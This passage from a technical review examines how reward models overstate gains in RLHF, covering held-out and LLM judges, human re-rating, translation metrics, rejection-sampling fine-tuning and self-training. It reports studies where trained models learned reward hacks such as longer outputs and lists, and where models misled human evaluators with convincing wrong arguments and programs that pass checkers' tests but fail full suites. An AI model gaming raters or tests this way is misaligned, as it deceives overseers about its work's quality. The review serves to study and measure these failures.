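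Habits that every reward model favours are harder to detect with a held-out reward model. The team trained language models separately against five reward models with different pretraining. On the helpfulness task, three of the five language models came to use lists in about half their responses, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human comparisons. On the Reddit task, all five produced much longer summaries. The team also trained language models for factual accuracy, using reward models that had learned to judge whether one text supports another. All five produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. The team found these habits by inspection, so it is unclear how much each one lowered quality.

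### Judges that took no part in the training signal

A developer can avoid the problem of common training data by asking a general-purpose language model to compare outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on their human comparisons. For each prompt, they asked it to choose the better of two responses, one from the starting model and one from the optimised model. Language models can favour whichever response comes first, so the team used both orders, collected eight answers for each, and took the majority verdict.

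Overoptimisation was more apparent in evaluations by PaLM 2 than in those by T5-XXL. As the KL penalty weakened, language models trained against the largest single proxies hardly fell in T5-XXL score, but their PaLM 2 win rates did fall at high KL divergence. The team concluded that evaluators trained on the same comparisons as the proxy can overstate performance. PaLM 2 was independent of those comparisons, though on the helpfulness task it came from the same family as the language model it was judging. That should matter little here, because both responses in each comparison came from that family. Such a judge may still share human weaknesses, such as a preference for confident prose, which it could have learned from human writing.

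Recent studies of remedies often rely on re-raters that were not independent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) addresses the problem in the treatment example. A reward model too simple to match people's preferences everywhere fits them best on outputs like those in its training data, and a split-data test misses the resulting error on other outputs.

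Their correction retrains the reward model partway through, using the old comparisons with new weights. Each comparison gets the weight

(probability of both responses under the current model) / (probability of both responses under the starting model)

so that comparisons between responses resembling the current outputs count for more. No new labels are necessary. On Reddit summaries, with a language model of 1 billion parameters, the win rate against human-written references rose from 62.9% with standard reinforcement learning to 73.6% with two rounds of retraining.

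The weights may explain only part of this. Such weights can vary enormously, so the method flattens them by raising them to the power of 0.001. A pair of responses that has become e^100 times less likely then keeps about 90% of its original weight. The method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent stage of training instead of the original model. In a test with one run per variant, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

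In the main experiments, Skywork, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, both labelled the training comparisons and served as the rater. A further experiment used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, in both roles, and the full method again beat standard training, by 70.4% to 57.0%. The result therefore does not depend on one particular source of labels. But as in any gold-model experiment, the same model supplied the labels and did the rating, so its ratings could not reveal errors in those labels.

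*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) includes a more independent check. Its training algorithm generates several outputs for each prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. Training makes an output more likely if this difference, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model's error turns a negative advantage positive, training reinforces an output that it should discourage.

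Their method calculates the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's final layer that would flip each sign, which they call the radius:

radius = size of the advantage / distance of the output from the group average

adjusted advantage = advantage × (1 − ε / radius)

The distance is between the reward model's internal representation of the output and the group's average representation. Outputs with a small radius get less weight, and training pushes those with a radius below ε in the opposite direction. Some caution is reasonable here, since noise may well explain why an output scores only just above the group average. A simpler version that considered only the size of the advantage achieved most of the improvement. Its win rate was 54.3%, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for uncorrected training.

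Those win rates again come from Skywork, which labelled the training comparisons and was also used to help choose settings such as ε. The team then re-rated the same 1-billion-parameter language models with GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3, neither of which had been used for labelling or for choosing settings. Gemma 3 is a 27-billion-parameter Google model from a different family than the language models, the proxies and the other raters.

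| | Skywork | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, uncorrected training | 21.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| Win rate, advantage-sign method | 60.0% | 78.5% | 43.7% |
| Difference in Bradley–Terry score | 1.73 | 2.21 | 1.62 |

The last row converts each win rate against the human-written references into a score difference, which adjusts for some judges giving higher win rates overall than others. The corrected model's lead is 94% as large under Gemma 3 as under Skywork, and Gemma 3 ranks the five training methods it rated in the same order as Skywork does. The comparison between methods therefore seems to depend little on biases specific to Skywork.

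However, much of the drop from 60.0% to 43.7% may reflect how each judge rates the human-written references, since Gemma 3 gave every method a lower win rate and GPT-4.1 Nano gave higher ones. The drop is therefore not a shortfall. Ono and colleagues report the starting model's win rate under Skywork (15.7%) but not under Gemma 3, which would be needed to calculate the re-rated gain.

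## Studies in which people re-rate the selected outputs

Held-out reward models and language-model judges are easy to use, but they can share the proxy's errors. A more direct test is to show people the optimised outputs and compare their choices with the reward model's predictions. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the optimised output 70% of the time (a lead of 0.85 on the Bradley–Terry scale) but they prefer it only 60% of the time (a lead of 0.41), just over half of the predicted gain is missing.

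### Early tests on summaries and web answers

Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the first such tests on their Reddit summaries. They trained an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters on about 47,000 comparisons, then optimised a series of language models against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each model's summaries with those written by the Reddit users.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually a higher predicted preference went with a lower real one. The paper presents this as a graph, which shows the shape of the decline better than its exact size. It also prints samples from a model 250 nats away from its starting point, and describes them as long, poor and full of idiosyncrasies, though still roughly faithful to the post. The models finally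 recommended were only 14 and 18 nats away.

Regression to the mean cannot cause such a reversal, so poor coverage in the training data is the more likely explanation. The early reward model's training data included summaries from only one reinforcement-trained model, at 1.8 nats. Its most heavily optimised best-of-n summaries came from best-of-63, at 3.2 nats. Before training their final reward model, the researchers added about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from models optimised against the early reward model.

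They also ran best-of-n with n up to 2,048. When best-of-n and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labellers judged their outputs about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved much further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues later found a similar pattern using a gold model instead of human labellers.

A reward model's rate of agreement with people is harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers on 71% of pairs from a small supervised model, but only 62% of pairs from their best reinforcement-trained model. Agreement between labellers fell almost as much, from 69% to about 60%, so most of the drop may come from pairs that are harder to rank. The same may have happened in Bai and colleagues' tests.

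Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found much closer agreement between the reward model's predictions and people's preferences. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and citing passages from the pages it opened. Fifty-six contractors provided demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between answers, spending roughly ten minutes on each comparison. The researchers used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train the reward models and kept the rest for evaluation.

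People preferred the best of 64 answers to an unselected answer from the same model 68% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.75. They preferred answers from a reinforcement-trained model 58% of the time, a lead of 0.32. The researchers predicted the best-of-n results by re-scoring the selected answers with a held-out reward model. Its predictions matched human preference well up to n = 64, the largest value tested, but the researchers expected it to overestimate preference at some larger n.

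This result supports the use of held-out reward models, but only for light optimisation, since best-of-64 is 3.2 nats from ordinary sampling. It does not show how far the outputs fell short of the proxy's predictions, because it compares people's judgements only with those of the held-out model. The proxy's predicted win rate could have been well above 68%.

Nakano and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their claim that the held-out model predicted preference well. One reason they suggest for reinforcement learning's weaker results is that the reward model was trained mainly on outputs from imitation-trained models and best-of-n. This may have made it harder to overoptimise by best-of-n than by reinforcement learning.

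### Translations chosen by a learned metric

Machine translation allows a stricter test, because professional translators can mark specific errors instead of giving an overall preference. The field also uses trained quality metrics that work much like reward models. BLEURT, for example, is a neural network fine-tuned on human ratings to predict how highly people would rate a candidate translation, given a reference translation by a person.

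In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used such metrics to select translations. For each source sentence, they drew 1,000 translations from one model. They scored each translation against the other samples, treating those samples as correct references, and kept the one with the highest average score. This method, called minimum Bayes risk decoding, resembles best-of-1,000 with the metric as the reward model.

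They then scored the selected translations against a human reference, so the scores no longer depended on which samples had happened to serve as references. Nine professional translators, four for English to German and five for the reverse direction, also marked the errors in each translation. A major error counted 5 points, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1. The main results for English to German follow. Higher metric scores and lower error scores are better.

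| Translation | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | YiSi | Translators' error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search (the usual method) | 26.8 | 71.6 | 85.3 | 2.03 |
| Selected with YiSi | 26.4 | 71.6 | 86.0 | 2.45 |
| Selected with BLEURT v0.1 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 84.3 | 1.57 |
| Selected with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 1.66 |
| Second human translation | 37.1 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 0.39 |

Selecting translations with either version of BLEURT cut the error score by about a fifth, but this improvement was much smaller than the metric's scores suggested. BLEURT v0.2 scored the translations it had selected as better than a professional's, but the translators gave them an error score more than four times as high as the professional's.

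The gap between beam search and the human translation provides a rough common scale. On BLEURT v0.2 the gap is 4.0 points, and selection raised the score by 7.4, or 185% of the gap. In the translators' ratings the gap is 1.64, and selection improved the rating by 0.37, or 22%. Relative to the gap, the improvement in the translators' ratings was therefore about an eighth of the improvement in BLEURT v0.2. The same calculation for BLEURT v0.1 also gives about an eighth.

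That fraction depends heavily on measuring gains against the distance between the beam-search output and the human translation. If BLEURT underrates human translations, this distance is too short on its scale and the surviving share looks too small. The comparison does not work for German to English, where the translators found fewer errors in the beam-search output (0.345) than in the human translation (0.447). Selection with BLEURT v0.2 reduced the error score for that language pair from 0.345 to 0.272, again by about a fifth, but the paper does not mark this difference as statistically significant.

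How much of the gain remains after re-rating depends heavily on the choice of automatic re-rater. The two BLEURT versions, v0.1 and v0.2, share an architecture and most of their human ratings. Measured by the distance to the human translation, 90% of the gain from selecting with v0.2 remained when v0.1 re-rated the outputs, and 61% of the gain from selecting with v0.1 remained when v0.2 re-rated them.

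YiSi is a more independent metric because it compares the meanings of words using a general language model and is not trained on human ratings. It scored both sets of BLEURT selections below the beam search output, although the translators found fewer errors in the selections. It also scored the human translation below the beam search output, so its independence did not make it an accurate measure of quality. Selecting outputs with YiSi raised their YiSi score slightly but raised the translators' error score by a fifth.

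Beam search also selects its output, since it searches for a translation to which the model gives a high probability. The experiment therefore compares two selection methods. It does not measure how much selection with BLEURT improves on a random draw from the same model, which is the gain best-of-n studies usually report.

### Answers that mislead the people who check them

The translators could reveal BLEURT's errors because they did not make the same ones. People are much less likely to expose errors that they share with the reward model, so the total overstatement has two parts:

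proxy gain − real gain = (proxy gain − human-rated gain) + (human-rated gain − real gain)

Human re-rating measures only the difference between the reward model's scores and human ratings. To measure the difference between human ratings and the truth, an experimenter needs tasks where the truth is known independently of the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

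In one study, a language model read a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answer. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning against two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

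The other task was to write programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, about 34 per problem on average. During training, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, which is a simpler rule than a learned reward model. The researchers chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

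Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, saw each question only once, and earned more for correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning made them more likely to approve the outputs but hardly changed how often the outputs were correct.

The published figures also show where the extra approvals came from. The last two rows below assume that correctness did not change. A rise in approvals of wrong outputs increases total approvals and total mistakes by the same amount, while a fall in approvals of correct outputs lowers approvals and adds to mistakes. Both rows can therefore be calculated from the two published changes. All figures are in percentage points of all outputs.

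| | Answers, specialised reward model | Answers, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in outputs approved | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in evaluators' mistakes | +15.6 | +7.4 | +14.4 |
| Implied change in wrong outputs approved | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
| Implied change in correct outputs approved | −4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Nearly all the additional outputs that evaluators approved were wrong. With the specialised reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after.

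A standard human evaluation would have recorded a clear success in all three cases. The evaluators were new, they did not know which model they were judging, and they had an incentive to be right. They put at least as much effort into judging the outputs produced after training as those produced before it. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs had become harder to check. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent and the evidence it invented was sometimes irrelevant, but after training the arguments were more coherent and the evidence more convincing. Wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared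 with 58% for the program written before training.

As a check, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning itself caused the problem, or that the tasks were too hard for the models to improve on.

The results do not reliably indicate how misleading commercial chatbots are, because the language models had only 7 billion parameters, the programming reward directly favoured programs that pass a couple of easy tests, and the evaluators had little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise, so it is unclear how much of the effect would disappear with slower or more expert checking.

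### Rater noise and rater bias

Asking more people helps with some of these errors but not with others. Suppose several people give an output a numerical rating:

rating = quality + shared bias + individual noise

Individual noise comes from slips, moods and personal taste. If it is independent between raters, averaging the ratings of nine people cuts its standard deviation to a third. Averaging does not change shared bias, which consists of errors that raters tend to make in the same direction, such as trusting invented statistics.

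Stiennon and colleagues report evidence of both random error and shared bias in labellers' ratings. When they took the majority verdict of three labellers instead of one, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, because a majority vote reduces random error. They also describe an earlier project in which labellers favoured summaries copied largely from the source, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. More labellers of the same kind would also have rated those summaries highly.

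A reward model's preference for longer summaries can include both a bias it shares with people and an error of its own. When people edited summaries to improve them, other people preferred the edited version 89% of the time if it was longer than the original and 76% if it was shorter. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 89% and 66% of the time, respectively. Human re-rating can reveal that the model prefers shorter edits less often than people do. But people also favoured the longer edits more often, and these figures don't show whether those edits were better or whether people simply like longer summaries.

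Nakano and colleagues asked WebGPT's raters to judge whether an answer's sources supported its claims, and did not require them to research the facts independently. This made the ratings more consistent but, as the researchers acknowledge, it also rewards a model for picking sources that look convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. New raters given the same instructions would reward the same behaviour.

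Noise causes a different problem in comparisons, because it pulls win rates towards 50% and does not cancel out. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts that raters as careful as its original labellers would prefer the optimised output 70% of the time. If the new raters answer a fifth of the comparisons at random, the observed preference will be

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the lead falls from 0.85 to 0.66. A developer would conclude that 22% of the gain was not real, even though only how carefully people read had changed. Collecting more comparisons would not correct this error, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 66% win rate.

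### What a sound re-rating needs

The selected outputs need new ratings that did not influence the selection or the reward model. The original labellers can provide them if the aim is only to measure the reward model's chance error. Looking for bias that the reward model shares with the labellers requires people with different weaknesses, such as subject experts, or the same kind of people with more time and better tools for checking. Where correctness can be established, as with the programs in Wen and colleagues' study, the developer should report it alongside the raters' approval.

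New raters can also judge by different criteria. For a comparison with popular Reddit answers, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions. This was closer to how ordinary readers would judge, but it made the criteria less clear. If new raters value brevity and the old ones valued detail, a lower win rate may reflect that difference rather than an error in the reward model's predictions.

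Raters should see the two outputs in random order, without knowing which came from the optimised model. Removing labels may not be enough, because raters can sometimes recognise a source by its writing style. Nakano and colleagues stripped the citations from WebGPT's answers before comparing them with answers from Reddit, but raters could still have told them apart by style. Comparing optimised and unoptimised outputs from the same language model reduces this problem, although training can also introduce a recognisable style.

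These studies need unselected outputs as controls. If optimised summaries beat human-written ones 60% of the time, that figure alone is not enough to measure the gain from optimisation, because the starting model's summaries might already have won 55% of the time. The same raters should therefore judge the starting model's summaries and the optimised ones during the same period.

Pairs of unselected outputs can also reveal careless raters. The reward model's predicted win rates for such pairs are free of selection effects, and the developer can check them against the original labellers' choices. If the new raters' choices on these pairs are closer to 50–50 than predicted, the same will be true of their choices on optimised outputs. Stiennon and colleagues used a similar check to detect changes in their labellers' standards over time. In most batches, they included comparisons between their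 supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and watched whether the preference rate drifted.

The number of comparisons has to suit the size of the effect. To tell a true preference of 55% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard formula is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single comparison under each hypothesis, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 1,050 comparisons. With only 200 comparisons, the chance is 29%, so the study would usually miss a real five-point preference.

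A direct comparison needs 783 judgements to tell a 55% preference from 50%, but some common designs need more. If raters compare both the optimised and the unselected outputs with a third set, such as human-written summaries, the developer has to estimate two win rates, and telling 55% from 50% requires about 1,570 comparisons for each win rate. If raters answer a fifth of the questions at random, a true preference of 55% appears as 54%, and a direct comparison needs about 1,220 judgements.

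These figures assume independent comparisons, so the comparisons should cover different prompts and come from many people. In the WebGPT project, five contractors provided about half of the data. If individual raters' preference rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and ten raters share the 783 comparisons equally, the chance of detecting a 55% preference falls from 80% to about 55%. More comparisons from the same ten people would help only a little, because the differences between raters alone leave a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

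At ten minutes per comparison, as in WebGPT, 783 comparisons take about 130 hours. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) note in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that human evaluations are often too small to distinguish the systems they compare because human ratings are expensive. They combine a few human ratings with many automatic ones.

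## Training examples selected for high reward

Developers also use high-scoring outputs as training data. A language model trained on an overrated output may repeat that output's faults on later prompts. But when the model trains on thousands of examples, a fault that occurs in only one of them tends to have little effect. How much of the selection error reaches the trained model therefore depends on whether the same faults recur across examples.

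### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The usual method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe a version with three steps:

1. The language model writes K outputs for each of 2,048 prompts.
2. A reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt.
3. The language model trains on the 2,048 kept outputs by ordinary next-word prediction.

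The newly trained model then generates the outputs for the next round, and this repeats until the reward stops rising. With K = 16 or 32, this took 10 to 12 rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same procedure for Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which were trained to imitate the best-scoring output for each prompt.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, instead keep every output that scores above a common threshold. They apply this method to machine translation. In a "Grow" step, the language model writes a large set of translations and the reward model scores them. Several "Improve" steps then train the language model on the translations that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the Improve steps reuse the same scored set because generating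 translations takes a lot of compute.

Unlike RAFT, a common threshold is affected by errors that the reward model makes equally on every translation of a sentence. If the model overrates them all, their ranking does not change, but the sentence supplies too many training examples, while sentences with underrated translations drop out. Because the scores are reused, a translation that scores too high by chance also keeps that score through every Improve step.

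### Best-versus-worst pairs

Some training methods need pairs of outputs with the better one labelled. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) build such pairs without new human labels. They train a preference model on human comparisons, draw 64 outputs for each new prompt, and pair the output that the preference model ranks highest with the one it ranks lowest. They then train a new reward model on an equal mixture of these pairs and the human comparisons.

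Their preference model compares two outputs at a time. Comparing every pair among the 64 would take 2,016 comparisons, so they run a knockout tournament instead. The outputs meet in random pairs, then winners play winners and losers play losers until one of each remains.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs makes wrong labels much rarer than pairing outputs at random. In the simple model where quality and independent error each account for half the variance in scores, a preference model mislabels 25% of random pairs. It mislabels only about 4% of pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 8 outputs, and about 0.1% when they are chosen from 64.

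Pace and colleagues also prove that if the preference model's predicted probabilities are within ε of the truth for every pair, then as N grows, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The condition is demanding because it must hold even for very rare outputs, which are more likely to end up in a pair when N is large.

In an experiment on Reddit summaries, adding labelled random pairs to the training data slightly reduced the reward model's agreement with people on held-out comparisons, from 70.9% to 70.2%. Adding best-versus-worst pairs instead raised it to 72.5%. When this new reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its pick beat a single unselected summary 90.4% of the time, up from 85.2%, as judged by a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons.

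Correctly labelled pairs can still teach a reward model to favour longer outputs. Suppose that quality accounts for half the variance in the preference model's scores, a bias towards length for 20%, and one-off error for the other 30%. With N = 64, nearly every label is right, but the winner is also the longer output in about 95% of pairs, compared with 65% for random pairs. Length therefore predicts the label almost as consistently as quality does. Checking the labels for errors would not reveal this, and the rater in the experiment might miss it too if it had learned to prefer longer summaries from the same group of labellers.

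### How many selected examples are wrong

On tasks with known answers, researchers can count the wrong training examples directly. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* for a form of self-training that selects examples by majority vote instead of a reward model. Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter language model, attempted each maths problem eight times. The researchers treated its most common answer as correct and trained it on a solution that reached that answer.

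The majority answers used as labels were wrong more often on harder problems. The error rate was 5–9% on problems of medium difficulty, 19–30% on a harder set, and 70–74% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Majority voting removes scattered mistakes, but if the model tends to make the same mistake each time, voting selects that mistake.

A correctness check removes these wrong labels, and *Beyond Human Data* (2023) uses one as a pass-or-fail reward to filter solutions to maths and coding problems. It is unclear how much this helps. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B only on its solutions to the harder set of problems that had correct final answers, and its accuracy on the AIME rose by 1.8 percentage points. Training with majority-vote labels for the same problems, where about a fifth to a third of the labels were wrong, changed accuracy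 by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs. With medium-difficulty training problems, filtering by correctness raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points in three runs, while majority voting changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. Xu and colleagues decline to rank the two methods on so few runs.

The source of the examples mattered more than the label errors. When the correct solutions came from gpt-oss-120b, a stronger OpenAI model, accuracy on the AIME rose by 13 to 16 points. Both sets of solutions had passed the same check, but only the stronger model's could expose Qwen3-8B to methods it rarely found by itself.

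Evidence on examples selected by a reward model is less direct. Pace and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge their pairs and present the results only as a graph. GPT-4's judgements matched a larger share of the labels as N rose, and eventually matched them more often than they matched the human labels that the labellers had been most confident about. Dong and colleagues and Gulcehre and colleagues report human ratings of the trained models' outputs, so those ratings don't show how many of the training examples were overrated.

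### What training keeps of the selection error

If a reward model happens to overrate an odd phrase in one answer, a language model trained on that answer learns nothing general from it, because the phrase is unrelated to other prompts. But if the reward model favours long answers, most of the selected examples will be long, and the language model can learn to write long answers.

Quality can be divided in the same way. A habit of checking calculations carries over to new prompts, but a lucky guess doesn't. The following example splits the best-of-16 gain of 1.77 among four components in proportion to their variance. It assumes that training transfers the learnable parts fully and the one-off parts not at all.

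| Component | Share of variance | Gain in selected examples | Gain in fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable quality | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| One-off quality | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Learnable error | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| One-off error | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.77 | 0.88 |

Half the gain in the selected examples is real, compared with 60% of the gain in the trained model's fresh outputs, because training has removed more error than quality. If learnable quality had a variance of 0.2 and learnable error a variance of 0.3, only 40% of the final gain would be real. Training therefore makes a reward gain more trustworthy only if quality is easier to learn than the reward model's biases.

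Repeating the process increases the learnable error. If the variances stayed the same, five rounds would produce five times as much learnable error as one, while the one-off error would not accumulate. Among the selected examples, learnable error would grow from 40% of the total error in the first round to 77% in the fifth. In practice, training makes a model's outputs less varied, so later rounds would probably add less learnable error.

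Dong and colleagues' results show that much of the selected examples' advantage does not carry over to the model trained on them. Their starting model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaged a reward of 0.77 on new prompts. The temperature in the table below controls how varied the sampled outputs are.

| Temperature and K | Best-of-K outputs from the starting model | Fresh outputs from the final model |
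|---|---|---|
| 0.7, K = 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 |
| 0.85, K = 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 |
| 1.0, K = 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| 1.0, K = 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 |

After all its rounds, the model was still well short of the score in the middle column. If it had imitated the selected examples perfectly, it would have reached that score after one round and gone higher in later rounds. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the score of the first selected examples by 0.93, but the final model's score by only 0.06. Dong and colleagues note that at the lower temperature the model scored much worse on new prompts than on its training prompts.

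Gulcehre and colleagues' translation results have a similar gap. After four Improve steps on a German-to-English dataset, the model was training on translations that had all scored 0.9 or higher, but its translations of new sentences averaged 0.78, up from 0.71 before the process began.

These drops in score are not shortfalls, because the same reward model scored both the selected examples and the fresh outputs. In the worked example, the score drops by 0.88, but 0.35 of that is real quality that the trained model failed to learn. To separate this lost quality from the rest of the drop, an independent rater would have to score both sets. If one-off error is diluted, the gap between the reward model's scores and the independent rater's should be smaller for the fresh outputs than for the selected examples.

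There is better evidence that learnable features carry over. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 232 correct solutions by gpt-oss-120b, it adopted that model's wordy style. The share of its answers that hit the 2,048-token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. The researchers had selected the solutions only for correctness, but nearly all shared that style. Eisenstein and colleagues' language models likewise picked up lists and longer summaries from their reward models through reinforcement learning.

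Outputs do not always get longer, though. In Dong and colleagues' data, the responses people preferred were 7% longer than those they rejected, so a reward model could easily have learned to favour length. Their RAFT models' outputs were, on average, between 3% shorter and 11% longer than the starting model's. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model made outputs 12–14% shorter. A limit of 128 new tokens per output left little room for growth, so the experiment is a weak test of length bias.

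Human ratings suggest that repeated selection adds error that the reward model cannot detect. Gulcehre and colleagues asked raters to score translations from 0 to 6. Every version of their method beat ordinary supervised training, but the raters ranked the versions differently from the reward model. On the German-to-English data, a second Grow step and its Improve steps raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.83, but the raters gave higher scores to the version with only one Grow step. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less accurate as the translations moved away from its training data. An accumulation of learnable error would produce the same result.

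### Selecting too strictly

An early study of strict selection, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021), tested the kind of simple classifier that developers use to pick good web pages for pretraining. Gao kept the amount of text left after filtering the same at every level of strictness. Stricter filtering improved the language model's results on a range of tasks up to a point, then made them worse.

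Gao attributed the decline to regressional Goodhart, but independent, normally distributed error cannot make quality fall as selection becomes stricter. A more likely cause is systematic error, such as higher scores for pages in a particular style. Strict filtering may also have removed whole topics, which would harm the language model even if each remaining page were excellent.

Tests on selected model outputs have mostly favoured stricter selection. In Dong and colleagues' experiments at a temperature of 0.85, the model's final reward rose from 2.18 with K = 8 to 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32. At a temperature of 1.0, seven human judges compared the K = 32 and K = 8 models on 100 prompts. They preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the K = 32 model's win rate was 58%, with a standard error of about 4 points.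 The win rate expected from the difference in reward was 54%, so there was no sign that the extra reward was spurious.

Pace and colleagues found that increasing N kept helping up to 64, the largest value they tried. Discarding the pairs about which the preference model was least confident helped further. In contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had found that removing low-confidence comparisons from human-labelled data made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering shrinks a human dataset that is expensive to replace, and because human labels on close pairs still contain information, whereas a preference model's labels on such pairs are mostly noise.

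RAFT and West-of-N may tolerate strict selection because they keep one example or pair for every prompt, so increasing K or N does not change the range of prompts. A threshold shared across prompts or a confidence filter can narrow that range. These tests also stopped at 64 outputs per prompt, which is light optimisation, so a decline could still appear at larger values.

### Phantom gains from self-training

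Selection effects can also distort the measurement of a trained model's gains. Researchers increasingly count the individual problems a model learns or loses, since an average can hide both. To check such counts, Xu and colleagues ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluations as the trained models. Because this control had not been trained, any apparent change in it had to be an artefact.

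With one answer per problem, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 of 200 maths problems and lose 9 between runs. The researchers had set it to always choose the most probable next token, which should give the same answer on each run. But the server processes many requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

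Another common statistic counts the problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once afterwards. When the researchers reran the untrained model, it solved 7 of the 25 AIME problems that it had never solved in its first 128 attempts. This is regression to the mean, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts and a 72% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128.

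A rule requiring two successes still counted 5.8% of the unsolved problems as learned over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, compared with 4.8% for one run of majority-vote training. The rule had looked perfect only because the researchers tested it on the same comparison they had used to devise it, in which all seven problems had exactly one success on the second run.

The final method pools eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem separately for a rise in its success rate. The test found no gains when each untrained evaluation was held out in turn and treated as a trained model. It found gains on 36 of 60 AIME problems in the first run of training on gpt-oss-120b's solutions, and on 19, 4 and 4 problems in three runs of majority-vote training.

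The difference was clearest on 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Training on the stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of these, compared with 0 to 2 for the forms of self-training. Self-training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments used one family of models and only three short rounds, so longer self-training might achieve more.

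One run of reinforcement learning on majority votes shows why checking the training labels is not enough. Between two rounds, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, but the share of test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

Self-training also caused real losses. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training on correct solutions raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 problems it had usually solved before. With majority-vote training, it lost 88, while the untrained control typically lost 8. In more than half of these cases, the success rate changed by more than it ever did for the untrained model. The problems were chosen from near the limit of the model's ability, where losses are easiest to detect, so the loss rate on ordinary problems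 would probably be lower.

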